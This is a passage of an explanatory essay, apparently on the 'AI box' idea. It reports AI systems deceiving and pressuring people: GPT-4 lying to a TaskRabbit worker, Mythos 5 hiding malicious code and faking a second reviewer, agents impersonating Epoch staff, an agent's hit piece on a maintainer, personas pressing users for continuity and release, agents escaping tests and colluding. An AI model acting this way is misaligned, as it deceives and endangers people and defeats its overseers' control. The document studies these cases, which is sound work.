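Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs held despite plain evidence. Clinicians do not yet know how often a chatbot starts psychosis and how often it only supplies the theme for an existing illness. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, describe a patient whose AI-themed psychosis occurred alongside psychosis brought on by substance use. They expect more people with psychotic disorders to take up AI themes, because delusions often reflect what preoccupies society. On this view, the chatbot may have supplied the theme of the patient's delusion, while the drugs or an underlying illness were the main cause of the psychosis.

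The researcher Morrin, interviewed in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, agrees that the mere idea of a new technology can inspire paranoid delusions. But he points out that a chatbot also responds to the person's beliefs and reinforces them, and he thinks this feedback loop may deepen and sustain delusions in a new way. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor thinks the models' agreeableness is the main design feature contributing to the problem. These views are compatible with Caldwell and Ho's, since a chatbot could prolong an illness it did not cause.

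Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told CNN in August 2025 that he had admitted 12 patients with psychosis that chatbots had partly made worse. He said the problem often began with loneliness. Other experts told CNN that cases often involve existing mental health problems or drug use. But one doctor's patients are a small and unusual sample, and they cannot show how many similar people use chatbots without harm.

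Several of the people who acted on a chatbot's story had no known history of psychosis. Brooks and James say they had none, and The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports that Gavalas had no documented mental health problems. Still, most were under some strain. Gavalas was going through a divorce and faced a domestic violence charge, Jane was seeking help for her mental health, and James was taking a low-dose antidepressant. Such troubles are so common that they would be a poor guide to who is at risk. They are also easier to notice afterwards, when a reporter is looking for an explanation.

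The word "delusion" also covers quite different states in these cases. The engineer always knew that Charlotte was a program, and his experience seems more like infatuation, so a company that screened its gatekeepers for psychosis would not have excluded him.

Published cases probably overstate how badly such episodes usually end. Etienne Brisson, who co-founded the support group that James joined, first wrote to about 25 people who had posted online about similar experiences. Around ten replied, and six described a death or a hospital stay. These people had something serious to report, so their stories don't establish how common such outcomes are among all users.

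### What they could have released

None of these people could have let an AI out of anything.

| Person and chatbot | What it asked for | What the person did | What they could release | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer and Charlotte | An answer on whether its captivity was ethical | Planned to recreate the character on a better model | Copies of their chats | A fresh conversation in which it boasted of manipulation |
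| James and ChatGPT | No first request known; it guided the work once he had decided | Spent $900 and misled his wife | Copies of their chats | An article about a similar case |
| Jane and a Meta chatbot | Help with a plan to break free | Not known to have helped | Copies of their chats | Not known |
| Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini (as alleged) | A robot body, and no witnesses | Went armed to a storage site | Copies of their chats | The truck did not exist |
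| Micky Small and ChatGPT | That she go and meet a soulmate | Went to both meetings | Copies of their chats | Nobody came, twice |

ChatGPT and Gemini run on their developers' servers, and users receive only the models' output. No command James typed in his basement could have fetched ChatGPT's weights, so any model on his machine was a different one. His $900 computer would almost certainly have been too small to run ChatGPT anyway. A robot would not have contained Gemini either, and a mannequin could not have run any software.

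The persona is easier to move than the system that produced it, because anyone with the logs can instruct another model to imitate the character. The engineer planned to do this, and admirers of other personas have since tried it. This copies a manner of speaking and some shared history, but it doesn't release the original system.

An AI that understood its situation and wanted to escape would have looked for someone with access to its weights, since James's computer or a mannequin would have been of little use to it. The plans were futile, which suggests that the models were continuing familiar stories about captive machines. However, a system that wanted to escape but misunderstood how it was stored might make the same mistakes.

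The people really were willing to help, though, and that could be dangerous even if no chatbot was freed. If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas was armed and waiting for a truck, and had been told to leave no witnesses. According to the headline of O'Brien's report, he resisted the call to violence, but the lawyers say the truck never came. A real delivery at that hour would have put the driver in danger, even though it would not have freed Gemini.

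## Campaigns to spread and preserve chatbot personas

James kept his basement project largely secret, but other users in 2025 posted many manifestos on Reddit that their chatbots had written. That August, users' devotion to GPT-4o helped get OpenAI to bring the model back after it had just been removed from ChatGPT. Sydney's fans had won little more than slightly longer chats. It is less clear whether GPT-4o itself did anything to bring about its return.

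### Lopez's search through Reddit

Adele Lopez began by asking what chatbots were doing with the users they had supposedly driven into psychosis. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on LessWrong in September 2025, she went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She concluded that psychosis was the exception and that she had mostly found chatbot personas that got their users to promote the personas' interests, which included creating more such personas. She called them Spiral personas because they wrote constantly about a spiral that stood for AI unity, self-awareness and growth.

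In a typical case, an ordinary Reddit account shows at most a new interest in ChatGPT or AI in April 2025, though its owner later says they "awakened" their ChatGPT around that time. In May they introduce the persona on several forums about AI sentience, with a few words of their own followed by its long manifesto. The pair call themselves a "dyad", and the persona soon writes most of the account's comments. In June they start a project together, and by July some accounts post almost nothing that a human wrote. Lopez assigned the stages to months partly to make the story easier to follow, and their order and timing vary.

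Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the first months of the year, and a sharp rise at the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, although most large models could continue a persona once it existed. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so something must have changed since then. Many people blamed a late-April update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering, but the rise had begun weeks earlier. Users often credited ChatGPT's new memory of past chats, but that arrived on 10 April, also slightly too late. Lopez therefore suspects an update of 27 March. Her only evidence for this is the timing, which she inferred from when people posted and what they later said about when their chatbot "woke up".

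Many of the joint projects produced seeds or spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to evoke a Spiral persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a record that defines one particular persona, so it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, and about half the time they produced a Spiral persona. One reader of her study said they had asked a chatbot to condense itself into a short "personality sigil", which then brought back the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the character.

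Other pairs founded forums and websites, or passed messages between two personas by copying and pasting. Some wrote manifestos for the next generation of models to absorb in training. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits, which their users probably could not read. Lopez decoded it and found commitments to non-violence and preserving life. Some personas also drafted plans to replace human civilisation, but she thought these plans were very silly.

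Of the personas' projects, Lopez objected least to advocacy for AI rights, and the personas that campaigned openly for rights seemed to her more honest than the rest. Personas made much the same demands from one case to another, and their main demand seemed to be for some way to continue after a chat ended. She noted that a persona's cause usually matched something the user already valued, so the user may have needed little persuading.

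### What her sample can support

Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that between 2,000 and tens of thousands of people were affected. Even 20,000 people would be about one in 9,500 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users she assumes elsewhere. Nobody knows how many people had long mystical conversations with GPT-4o without being persuaded, so her cases cannot show how likely such a conversation was to persuade someone.

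Because she searched public posts on Reddit, her sample exaggerates how far such personas tend towards publicity, and this bias affects her central finding most. A persona that asked for secrecy, as ChatGPT did when it encouraged James to deceive his wife, would not have appeared in the sample. The sample can still show what these pairs of users and personas published.

Public posts also rarely show whose idea it was to publish them. Lopez found few full transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a seed prompt. She believed that GPT-4o sometimes produced a Spiral persona without one, but had no transcript of this. She had one good transcript of a persona leading its user into delusion.

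Similar caution applies to her risk factors. She thought the strongest were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. She had no comparison group, and people who write openly about such things are easier to identify. No one else checked her decisions about which accounts belonged to the pattern.

One critic objected that the study includes almost nothing about what the users believed. The critic compared this to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build halls to read it aloud in, without mentioning that Christians spread it because they think it is true. If users believe that a sentient being needs help, the critic argued, their posting is misguided altruism and needs no special explanation. Lopez replied that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostility. She agreed that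 many acted from kindness and curiosity, but thought the personas also fed their users' sense of importance. Another reader suspected that the self-importance had come first. The study includes no interviews, which might have helped to settle this.

### A character, a contagion or a story

Lopez argues that the persona is the agent and the model is only what it runs on. The same persona can move to another company's model, and people with very different interests end up posting about the same few themes. A character in a story has motives, and a model that plays the character imitates them. Once the persona addresses a real person who takes it seriously, she argues, those imitated motives have real effects, and it makes little practical difference that they began as fiction. She thinks the personas most likely harm people without intending to, much as a biological parasite does.

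In early 2026 Raymond Douglas proposed that the persona is a symptom of a spreading pattern of information, which can exist in both people and models, somewhat like a virus. He argued that variants that lead people to copy them become more common, whatever the persona intends. A persona might sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that exploits its users, so people cannot judge the danger by how kind it seems. Its apparent suffering might also persist because it leads people to copy the pattern.

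Douglas drew testable predictions from parasitology. A parasite that needs a long relationship with its host does better if it causes little harm, while one that spreads quickly can thrive while causing more. He therefore expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, some suited to long companionship and others to rapid posting. He also expected traits that help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity and demanding rights, to persist, while decorative traits such as spirals would drift. He wrote that if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection, though he allowed that a small affected population might pass through too few generations for strains to form.

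A third view is that the model produces the story users seem to want. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay for people who believe this has happened to them, traces such conversations to sycophancy. A language model can infer a great deal about an author from small clues in the text, so leading questions about consciousness reveal which conversation the user wants. The essay quotes a person who had a psychotic episode after about a week of such conversations. They had treated the chatbot's consciousness as a working hypothesis and realized only afterwards that their leading questions had produced leading replies.

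OpenAI's description of its training is consistent with this. The company released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new training. But training a model to please people does not explain why spirals came up in so many users' conversations. Supporters of the story account can answer that everyone was talking to the same model, which had a limited stock of mystical material. One of Lopez's readers produced samples from 2023 in which earlier models write about their own awareness in similar terms.

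The shared themes are thus weaker evidence for Lopez's view than they first appear, and they count somewhat against Douglas's. Lopez reports that users were upset to find their supposedly private insights on other people's pages and thought someone had stolen them. If the themes arose separately in most conversations, nothing needed to spread between them. Another reader compared a seed to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in a way they already could. Such a seed would carry very little information and would only trigger what the model could already do.

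| Account | What does the persuading | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez | The persona, acting on its own motives | It raises its survival with users who have shown no interest, and tries another approach when they decline |
| Douglas | A pattern of text that gets itself copied | Later seeds work better than earlier ones, and a change made to one seed reappears in its descendants |
| *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* | The model, fitting its replies to the user | The persona's aims follow the user's hints and fade when the user changes the subject |

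Researchers could test all three with scripted users. Some would hint at consciousness, and others would ask only for recipes or help with code. Half of each group would then refuse to post anything on the chatbot's behalf, and the researchers would record what the chatbot did next. To test the seeds, they would compare each one with an ordinary paragraph of the same length about mysticism. Lopez had a success rate of about half but no such comparison, so the seeds may work no better than any mystical opening. The tests would have to include GPT-4o, because its successors may behave differently.

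The few reports since then fit the story account best. Lopez saw the activity cool in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although new cases continued to appear. In a discussion of Douglas's argument, someone who had tracked the original cases, apparently Lopez, said that only about half were still active in December. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk estimated that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Losing GPT-4o should have mattered more if the personas depended mainly on that model's habits than if they were good at spreading between models. But neither estimate comes from a systematic count, and the activity would also have declined if it were a passing fashion.

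### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. Willison noted that the older models disappeared from an account when it received GPT-5, with no transition period. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to complaints on Reddit that the company had heard them and would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Within days, OpenAI restored it as an optional older model.

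In September OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the switch could happen mid-chat. Campaigners who had won back access to GPT-4o complained that another model sometimes answered when they selected it. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that he hoped it "dies soon".

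On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. OpenAI also said that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models. This time the protests did not change the decision. According to OpenAI's help page, business and educational customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, after which no plan included it.

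Some accounts give the wrong date for its removal from the API, the service through which programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says that OpenAI ended API access in February, but OpenAI's January announcement said that nothing in the API was changing at that time. Wu's account explains most of the discrepancy: on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, but an older version from November 2024 was still available when Wu wrote.

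### What the campaigners wanted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from the first wave of protest, all tagged #keep4o and written by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and about 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. One user mourned a persona called Rui, who they believed could not exist without GPT-4o. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again.

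Many also objected to losing the choice. Posts that mentioned this were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). The share was 51.6% among the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, but that sample is too small to be reliable. Posts about lost choice did not contain significantly more language of grief or friendship. People therefore seem to have resented how OpenAI removed GPT-4o, separately from their affection for it.

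Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. About 12% made broader claims about the rights and welfare of humans as well as AI. If these figures are right, only a minority of the demands were made for the model's own sake. Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, for the main classification, and the checks against a human reader are incomplete, so the percentages are approximate.

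Many of the #keep4o posters thought that their persona could not survive on another model, whereas the people in Lopez's pairs who wrote spores believed that a persona could, and some took theirs elsewhere. Only about 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Someone who believed that Rui existed only in GPT-4o could save him only by changing OpenAI's mind.

| Group | What the chatbot asked for | What people did | What they could release | What stopped it |
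|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with Spiral personas | Continuity, rights and more personas, by Lopez's account | Posted seeds, spores and manifestos | Prompts and records of chats | Often a lie too obvious to believe; for some, perhaps the loss of GPT-4o |
| #keep4o campaigners | No request known | Posted, petitioned and wrote to OpenAI's staff | Nothing, since OpenAI controlled the model | OpenAI retired it despite the protests |

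### Attachment and persuasion

People can fight to keep something because they are attached to it, without anyone persuading them to. Customer protests led Coca-Cola to bring back its old recipe in 1985, less than three months after replacing it. GPT-4o persuaded its users to save it only if something it wrote made them campaign more than they otherwise would have.

The evidence that people missed GPT-4o is very strong. Protesters' posts describe lost companionship, disrupted work and dislike of GPT-5. OpenAI said it restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. The company had an interest in describing the protest as product feedback, but the posts largely support that description.

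There is also some evidence that GPT-4o helped to write the appeals. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces two posts from about 12 August in which roon said he had received "quite a few" private messages asking for GPT-4o's return. He wrote that many of them were "clearly written by 4o", which he found unsettling. He was judging by style and published neither the messages nor a count. He is probably right about many of them, since GPT-4o's style was easy to recognise and Lopez's pairs routinely wrote together. But someone who uses a chatbot to write all their letters, or to translate them into English, would naturally use it for this one too, so roon's remark doesn't establish who thought of sending the messages. He posted it several days after Altman had promised to restore the model, so the messages may have had no part in that decision.

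No published conversation shows GPT-4o asking a user to campaign against its removal, though some such conversations probably took place. A persona that had spent months writing about its fear of endings would readily have written a plea once its user mentioned the retirement, and some of Lopez's pairs grieved publicly in August. But a plea that follows such news fits all three accounts of the Spiral personas. Logs in which GPT-4o raised the subject with people who had come for help with a spreadsheet, and pressed them to write to OpenAI, would be stronger evidence. The campaign's speed makes a coordinated effort by the model less likely, because OpenAI had given users no transition period and Altman gave way a day after the launch.

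Lopez goes further and says GPT-4o "inspired" the campaign. That is true in the sense that people became devoted to it because of its warmth, much of which came from how OpenAI trained it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This could happen even if the model never mentions its own future. A company that trains a chatbot to be liked also makes it harder to withdraw, and the most popular models will tend to last longest.

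The campaign also did not come close to freeing GPT-4o from OpenAI's control. The model returned to the same servers, and OpenAI then added the switching that users disliked. Publishing the weights would have been a real release, because anyone with enough hardware could then have run GPT-4o indefinitely. Some campaigners asked for this, but fewer than 4% of the posts that made demands called for any long-term preservation or independent use.

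Lopez worries that later models will learn that the tactic works, because their training text will include accounts of the campaign. That text will also record that it worked only once. OpenAI reversed itself in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new and users had been given no transition period. It held firm six months later, when the protest was larger but few of its users still chose the older model.

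## AI agents that pressured people, and escapes in which nobody was persuaded

The chatbots in the earlier episodes could do little except write to their users. An AI agent is a language model that can also act through tools such as a browser or an email account. It can contact people who never chose to talk to it, and some of them have something real to grant or refuse, which makes them better stand-ins for a gatekeeper than Lemoine or James.

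### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA

The best-known early case comes from a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 answered that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle.

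The researchers steered this exercise heavily. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and told it what appeared on the screen. The researcher also suggested TaskRabbit. The researchers had the model write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Nobody is known to have told it to lie, so the lie seems to have been the model's own idea.

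The worker did a small paid job and had not refused it, so GPT-4 had to overcome only a brief suspicion. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own.

### An agent attacks a maintainer

Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun offered Matplotlib a small speed improvement on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought that the contribution was clearly an AI's work and that the account ran on OpenClaw, a program for running one's own AI agents. Shambaugh rejected the change. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog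 post that accused him of prejudice.

Shambaugh explained his two reasons for refusing in a follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to spare its volunteers work. He had also written up this task as practice for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than fixing it himself would have taken. He and others on the project later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having.

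The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human help. The operator apologised, but claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces a later post by Shambaugh, adds that the operator switched between several companies' models so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

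On this account, the operator asked for code and the agent came up with the attack itself, but the account comes from an anonymous person with an obvious interest in denying responsibility. Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had suggested how an agent might launch such an attack without being told to. Each OpenClaw agent has a "soul" file, which describes its personality and can be edited by both the operator and the agent. The default text includes instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. An agent with these instructions might treat a refusal as an obstacle to being helpful and look for a way around it. One of Shambaugh's readers thought it far more likely that a human had asked for an emotional reply about discrimination.

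Shambaugh considers the difference unimportant, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people. He is right about the danger to maintainers, but the difference matters to the fourth part of the box claim, that the AI itself works for its release. If the operator is telling the truth, the agent responded to a refusal by switching from offering code to attacking the person who had declined it, whereas Sydney had only repeated itself. The agent was still trying to get a contribution accepted, and nothing in the case suggests that it sought more freedom.

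Shambaugh's refusal held partly because he was applying a rule, so he didn't have to win an argument about whether the code was good. An insult gave him no new reason to accept it. The dispute was also public, so his colleagues could look at the code themselves.

The agent did better with bystanders. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took its side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post and readers had not seen his account or the original discussion. He thought the post had persuaded these commenters. It probably did persuade some, but others may already have disliked the rule. One reader who had seen Shambaugh's explanation still argued that he should have judged the code on its performance, whoever wrote it.

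### False colleagues and a suspicious student

The clearest case of an agent pressuring someone who resisted comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs of seven models. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge inside a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July that went beyond the test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run.

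These figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs it took part in (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The percentages are a poor guide to how either model behaves in general because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that others had left online.

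The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*. The agent, running on Mythos 5, searched the web for terms from the fictional network and by coincidence found a real, unrelated project. It wrongly concluded that getting its code into that project would get it into the simulated network. It then submitted a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside and wrote to the maintainers under invented names to press them to approve it.

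Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for open-source work when he spotted the malicious code and posted a warning. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), the agent insisted that the update was harmless. It then used a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree with itself. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it plans to wait a few minutes so that the second opinion "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

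Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude for a second opinion, unaware that he was arguing with another model from the same company. Both checks supported him. The agent then altered the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent claimed the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. The maintainer rejected the update "for security reasons".

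According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people or told it not to. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the instructions mistakenly put the intended starting point off limits, which made the task harder. That may have pushed the agents towards more drastic methods, but agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated them as real and sometimes as part of the test.

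This agent came closer to the fourth part of the box claim than any chatbot in the earlier episodes. It kept pressuring people who were blocking it and found new approaches when the old ones failed. AISI has the full record of the run, whereas the Gavalas case rests on excerpts chosen by lawyers. But the agent was trying to get into something, not out. It already had internet access, and approval of its code would not have freed it from anything.

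The agent hid what the code would do, so a maintainer who approved it would have been agreeing to a bug fix rather than knowingly releasing the agent. Yudkowsky's protocol excludes wins of this sort. The attempt is better evidence about social engineering than about whether an AI can persuade someone who understands the choice.

Unlike a gatekeeper in the game, Demir could test the code himself, and nothing the two accounts said could change what the code did. He could also stop to think and ask for advice. The maintainer, who had the final decision, received a warning from someone with no stake in the outcome and would lose only a small bug fix by saying no.

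None of this was a designed safeguard, and Demir was a passer-by. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A busy volunteer might well have accepted a plausible repair without first running it in isolation.

### Hundreds of messages to Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had set its agents the task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), a Polish report, says that the agents' instructions included repeated orders never to give up. On 20 October 2026 about 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation whose benchmark supposedly contained the problems. Epoch's staff noticed and, knowing that they were dealing with AI agents, opened a "hotline" through which the agents could write to them.

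In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, or about one every 22 seconds. In some, they impersonated real Epoch employees. In others, they posed as engineers and auditors and demanded access to test data. Epoch AI states in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November. It told Epoch that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

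The hotline resembled an AI box in one respect, since AI systems trying to gain access could send text to people able to grant it. But the test was very easy for those people, because they had opened the line to study the agents and, as staff of a small organisation, could readily check whether a colleague had sent a message. A stranger at a large company might have found the same claims harder to dismiss.

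| Person and system | What it asked for | What the person did | What they could release | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hired worker and GPT-4 | The solution to a CAPTCHA | Solved it | Entry past one puzzle | Nothing, since the request succeeded |
| Scott Shambaugh and MJ Rathbun | Acceptance of its code | Refused, and wrote about the attack | A change to Matplotlib | The project's rule on human involvement |
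| The maintainer of myNetwork and Mythos 5 | Approval of a bug fix that hid malicious code | Rejected it | Malicious code into a public program | A student's warning and his test of the code |
| Epoch AI's staff and Trajectory's agents | Access to test data | Let them write, and watched | Private test records | The staff knew that the senders were agents |

### Escapes with nobody to persuade

Other agents reached outside systems in 2026 without persuading anyone. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped through technical weaknesses and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Redwood Research, which helped investigate, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

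Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had reached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Gooding recounts that in one test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Automated scanners installed it before any person intervened.

No official report on these incidents is known to record an agent persuading a person to grant it access. AISI named the deception of people as the biggest difference between its own case and the earlier ones, which centred on agents reaching computer systems. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) also singled out this deception as the new and troubling element. AISI would have had little reason to draw that contrast if an agent in the earlier cases had talked an engineer into giving it access.

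The record is incomplete, though, because the investigation by Redwood and METR (2026), another research organisation, concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen agents break out of their test environments as early as May. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The team had six days to go through the messages and 1,300 transcripts, and relied on AI for much of the reading.

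Text does seem to have drawn in other agents. In the typical case METR describes, an agent came across the unsanctioned message board and then joined the attack. The 700 agents that joined were about 58% of those communicating. Some may have joined because another agent's message changed what they were trying to do, and others because the board had useful instructions for a task they were already pursuing. Either way, this is a problem for Bostrom's suggestion of showing people an answer only when several oracles agree on it, because that check offers little protection if the oracles can find a way to confer.

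These incidents count against the fifth part of the box claim, that release is one voluntary act by one person. Yampolskiy and others had foreseen technical escape routes, and agents can now use some of them. These routes also have a practical advantage over persuasion, because an agent can probe a computer system many times without making it harder to breach, whereas pressure on a person can prompt them to check more carefully, as it did with Demir.

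But the tests are weak evidence of which route a boxed AI would prefer, because their designers asked the agents to hack, gave them tools for it and measured their success. An AI with only a text channel to a single guard would have fewer technical options and more reason to try to influence the guard. Reaching an outside system is also less than a full release, since a model can act on that system while still running where it was.

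### Connected by choice

In the early texts, the AI's makers keep it off the internet until they trust it. Developers of real models mostly connected them to the internet without waiting for that trust, and no model had to argue for the connection.

| Date | What developers connected |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | OpenAI described WebGPT, a research model that searched the web and read pages |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot with live web search |
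| March 2023 | OpenAI announced plugins, which linked ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services |
| October 2024 | Anthropic offered developers a version of Claude that could operate a computer by mouse and keyboard |
| January 2025 | OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a browser to fill in forms and place orders |
| Early 2026 | OpenClaw popularised agents that run continuously and take instructions by messaging app |
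| October 2026 | OpenAI was rolling out Dots, agents that work in the background across a user's other software |

The last two dates come from Hahnekamp (2026), in the industry newsletter *Quantized AI 26/09*. Chalmers had expected people to extend an AI's access because so much of its usefulness depends on it, and that is the most likely reason they did so here. Customers value a model more if it can read today's news or book a flight.

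AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with these models, and such an attacker would have the internet. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found the agents' attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off too. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to require a justification each time it grants internet access, and to monitor agents as they work so it can block actions before they happen.

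Users now do most of what remains of the gatekeeper's job. Hahnekamp notes that Dots have read-only access during background research in connected software, and that their other actions depend on the user's permissions and approvals. Each approval is a small decision about one agent, unlike the single choice to open a box, and a user who tires of the requests can grant a broad permission. MJ Rathbun's operator had given the agent its own accounts and says they did not read the attack on Shambaugh before the agent published it. If so, the agent did not need to persuade anyone to let it publish.

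## What experiments and usage data show about chatbot persuasion

Nobody knows what Lemoine or James would have done if their chatbots had answered differently. Experiments can address that kind of question by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing what they think or do afterwards. Since 2025, researchers have run such experiments on more than 100,000 people. The researchers told the models to persuade, so the results show how well models persuade on request but reveal little about whether they would try to without being asked.

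### How far a conversation moves opinion

The largest experiment, reported by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved average agreement by 11.8 percentage points towards the side it argued for.

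Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both were thought to be equally large. The newer version dates from 27 March, the day of the update that Lopez suspects of setting off the Spiral personas. The shared date may point to a connection, but the experiment tested only how well models argued for a policy on instruction, which differs from drawing a user into a mystical story.

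The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one this model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for models whose weights are public. It raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

Of the instructions the researchers tried, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It shifted listeners' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than either. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

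These results give little support to the idea that persuasion rises steeply with a model's general ability. At the measured rate, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power would be about three points more persuasive. But all the models tested were far from superintelligent, and the trend may not hold for a very different kind of mind.

### Models against paid human persuaders

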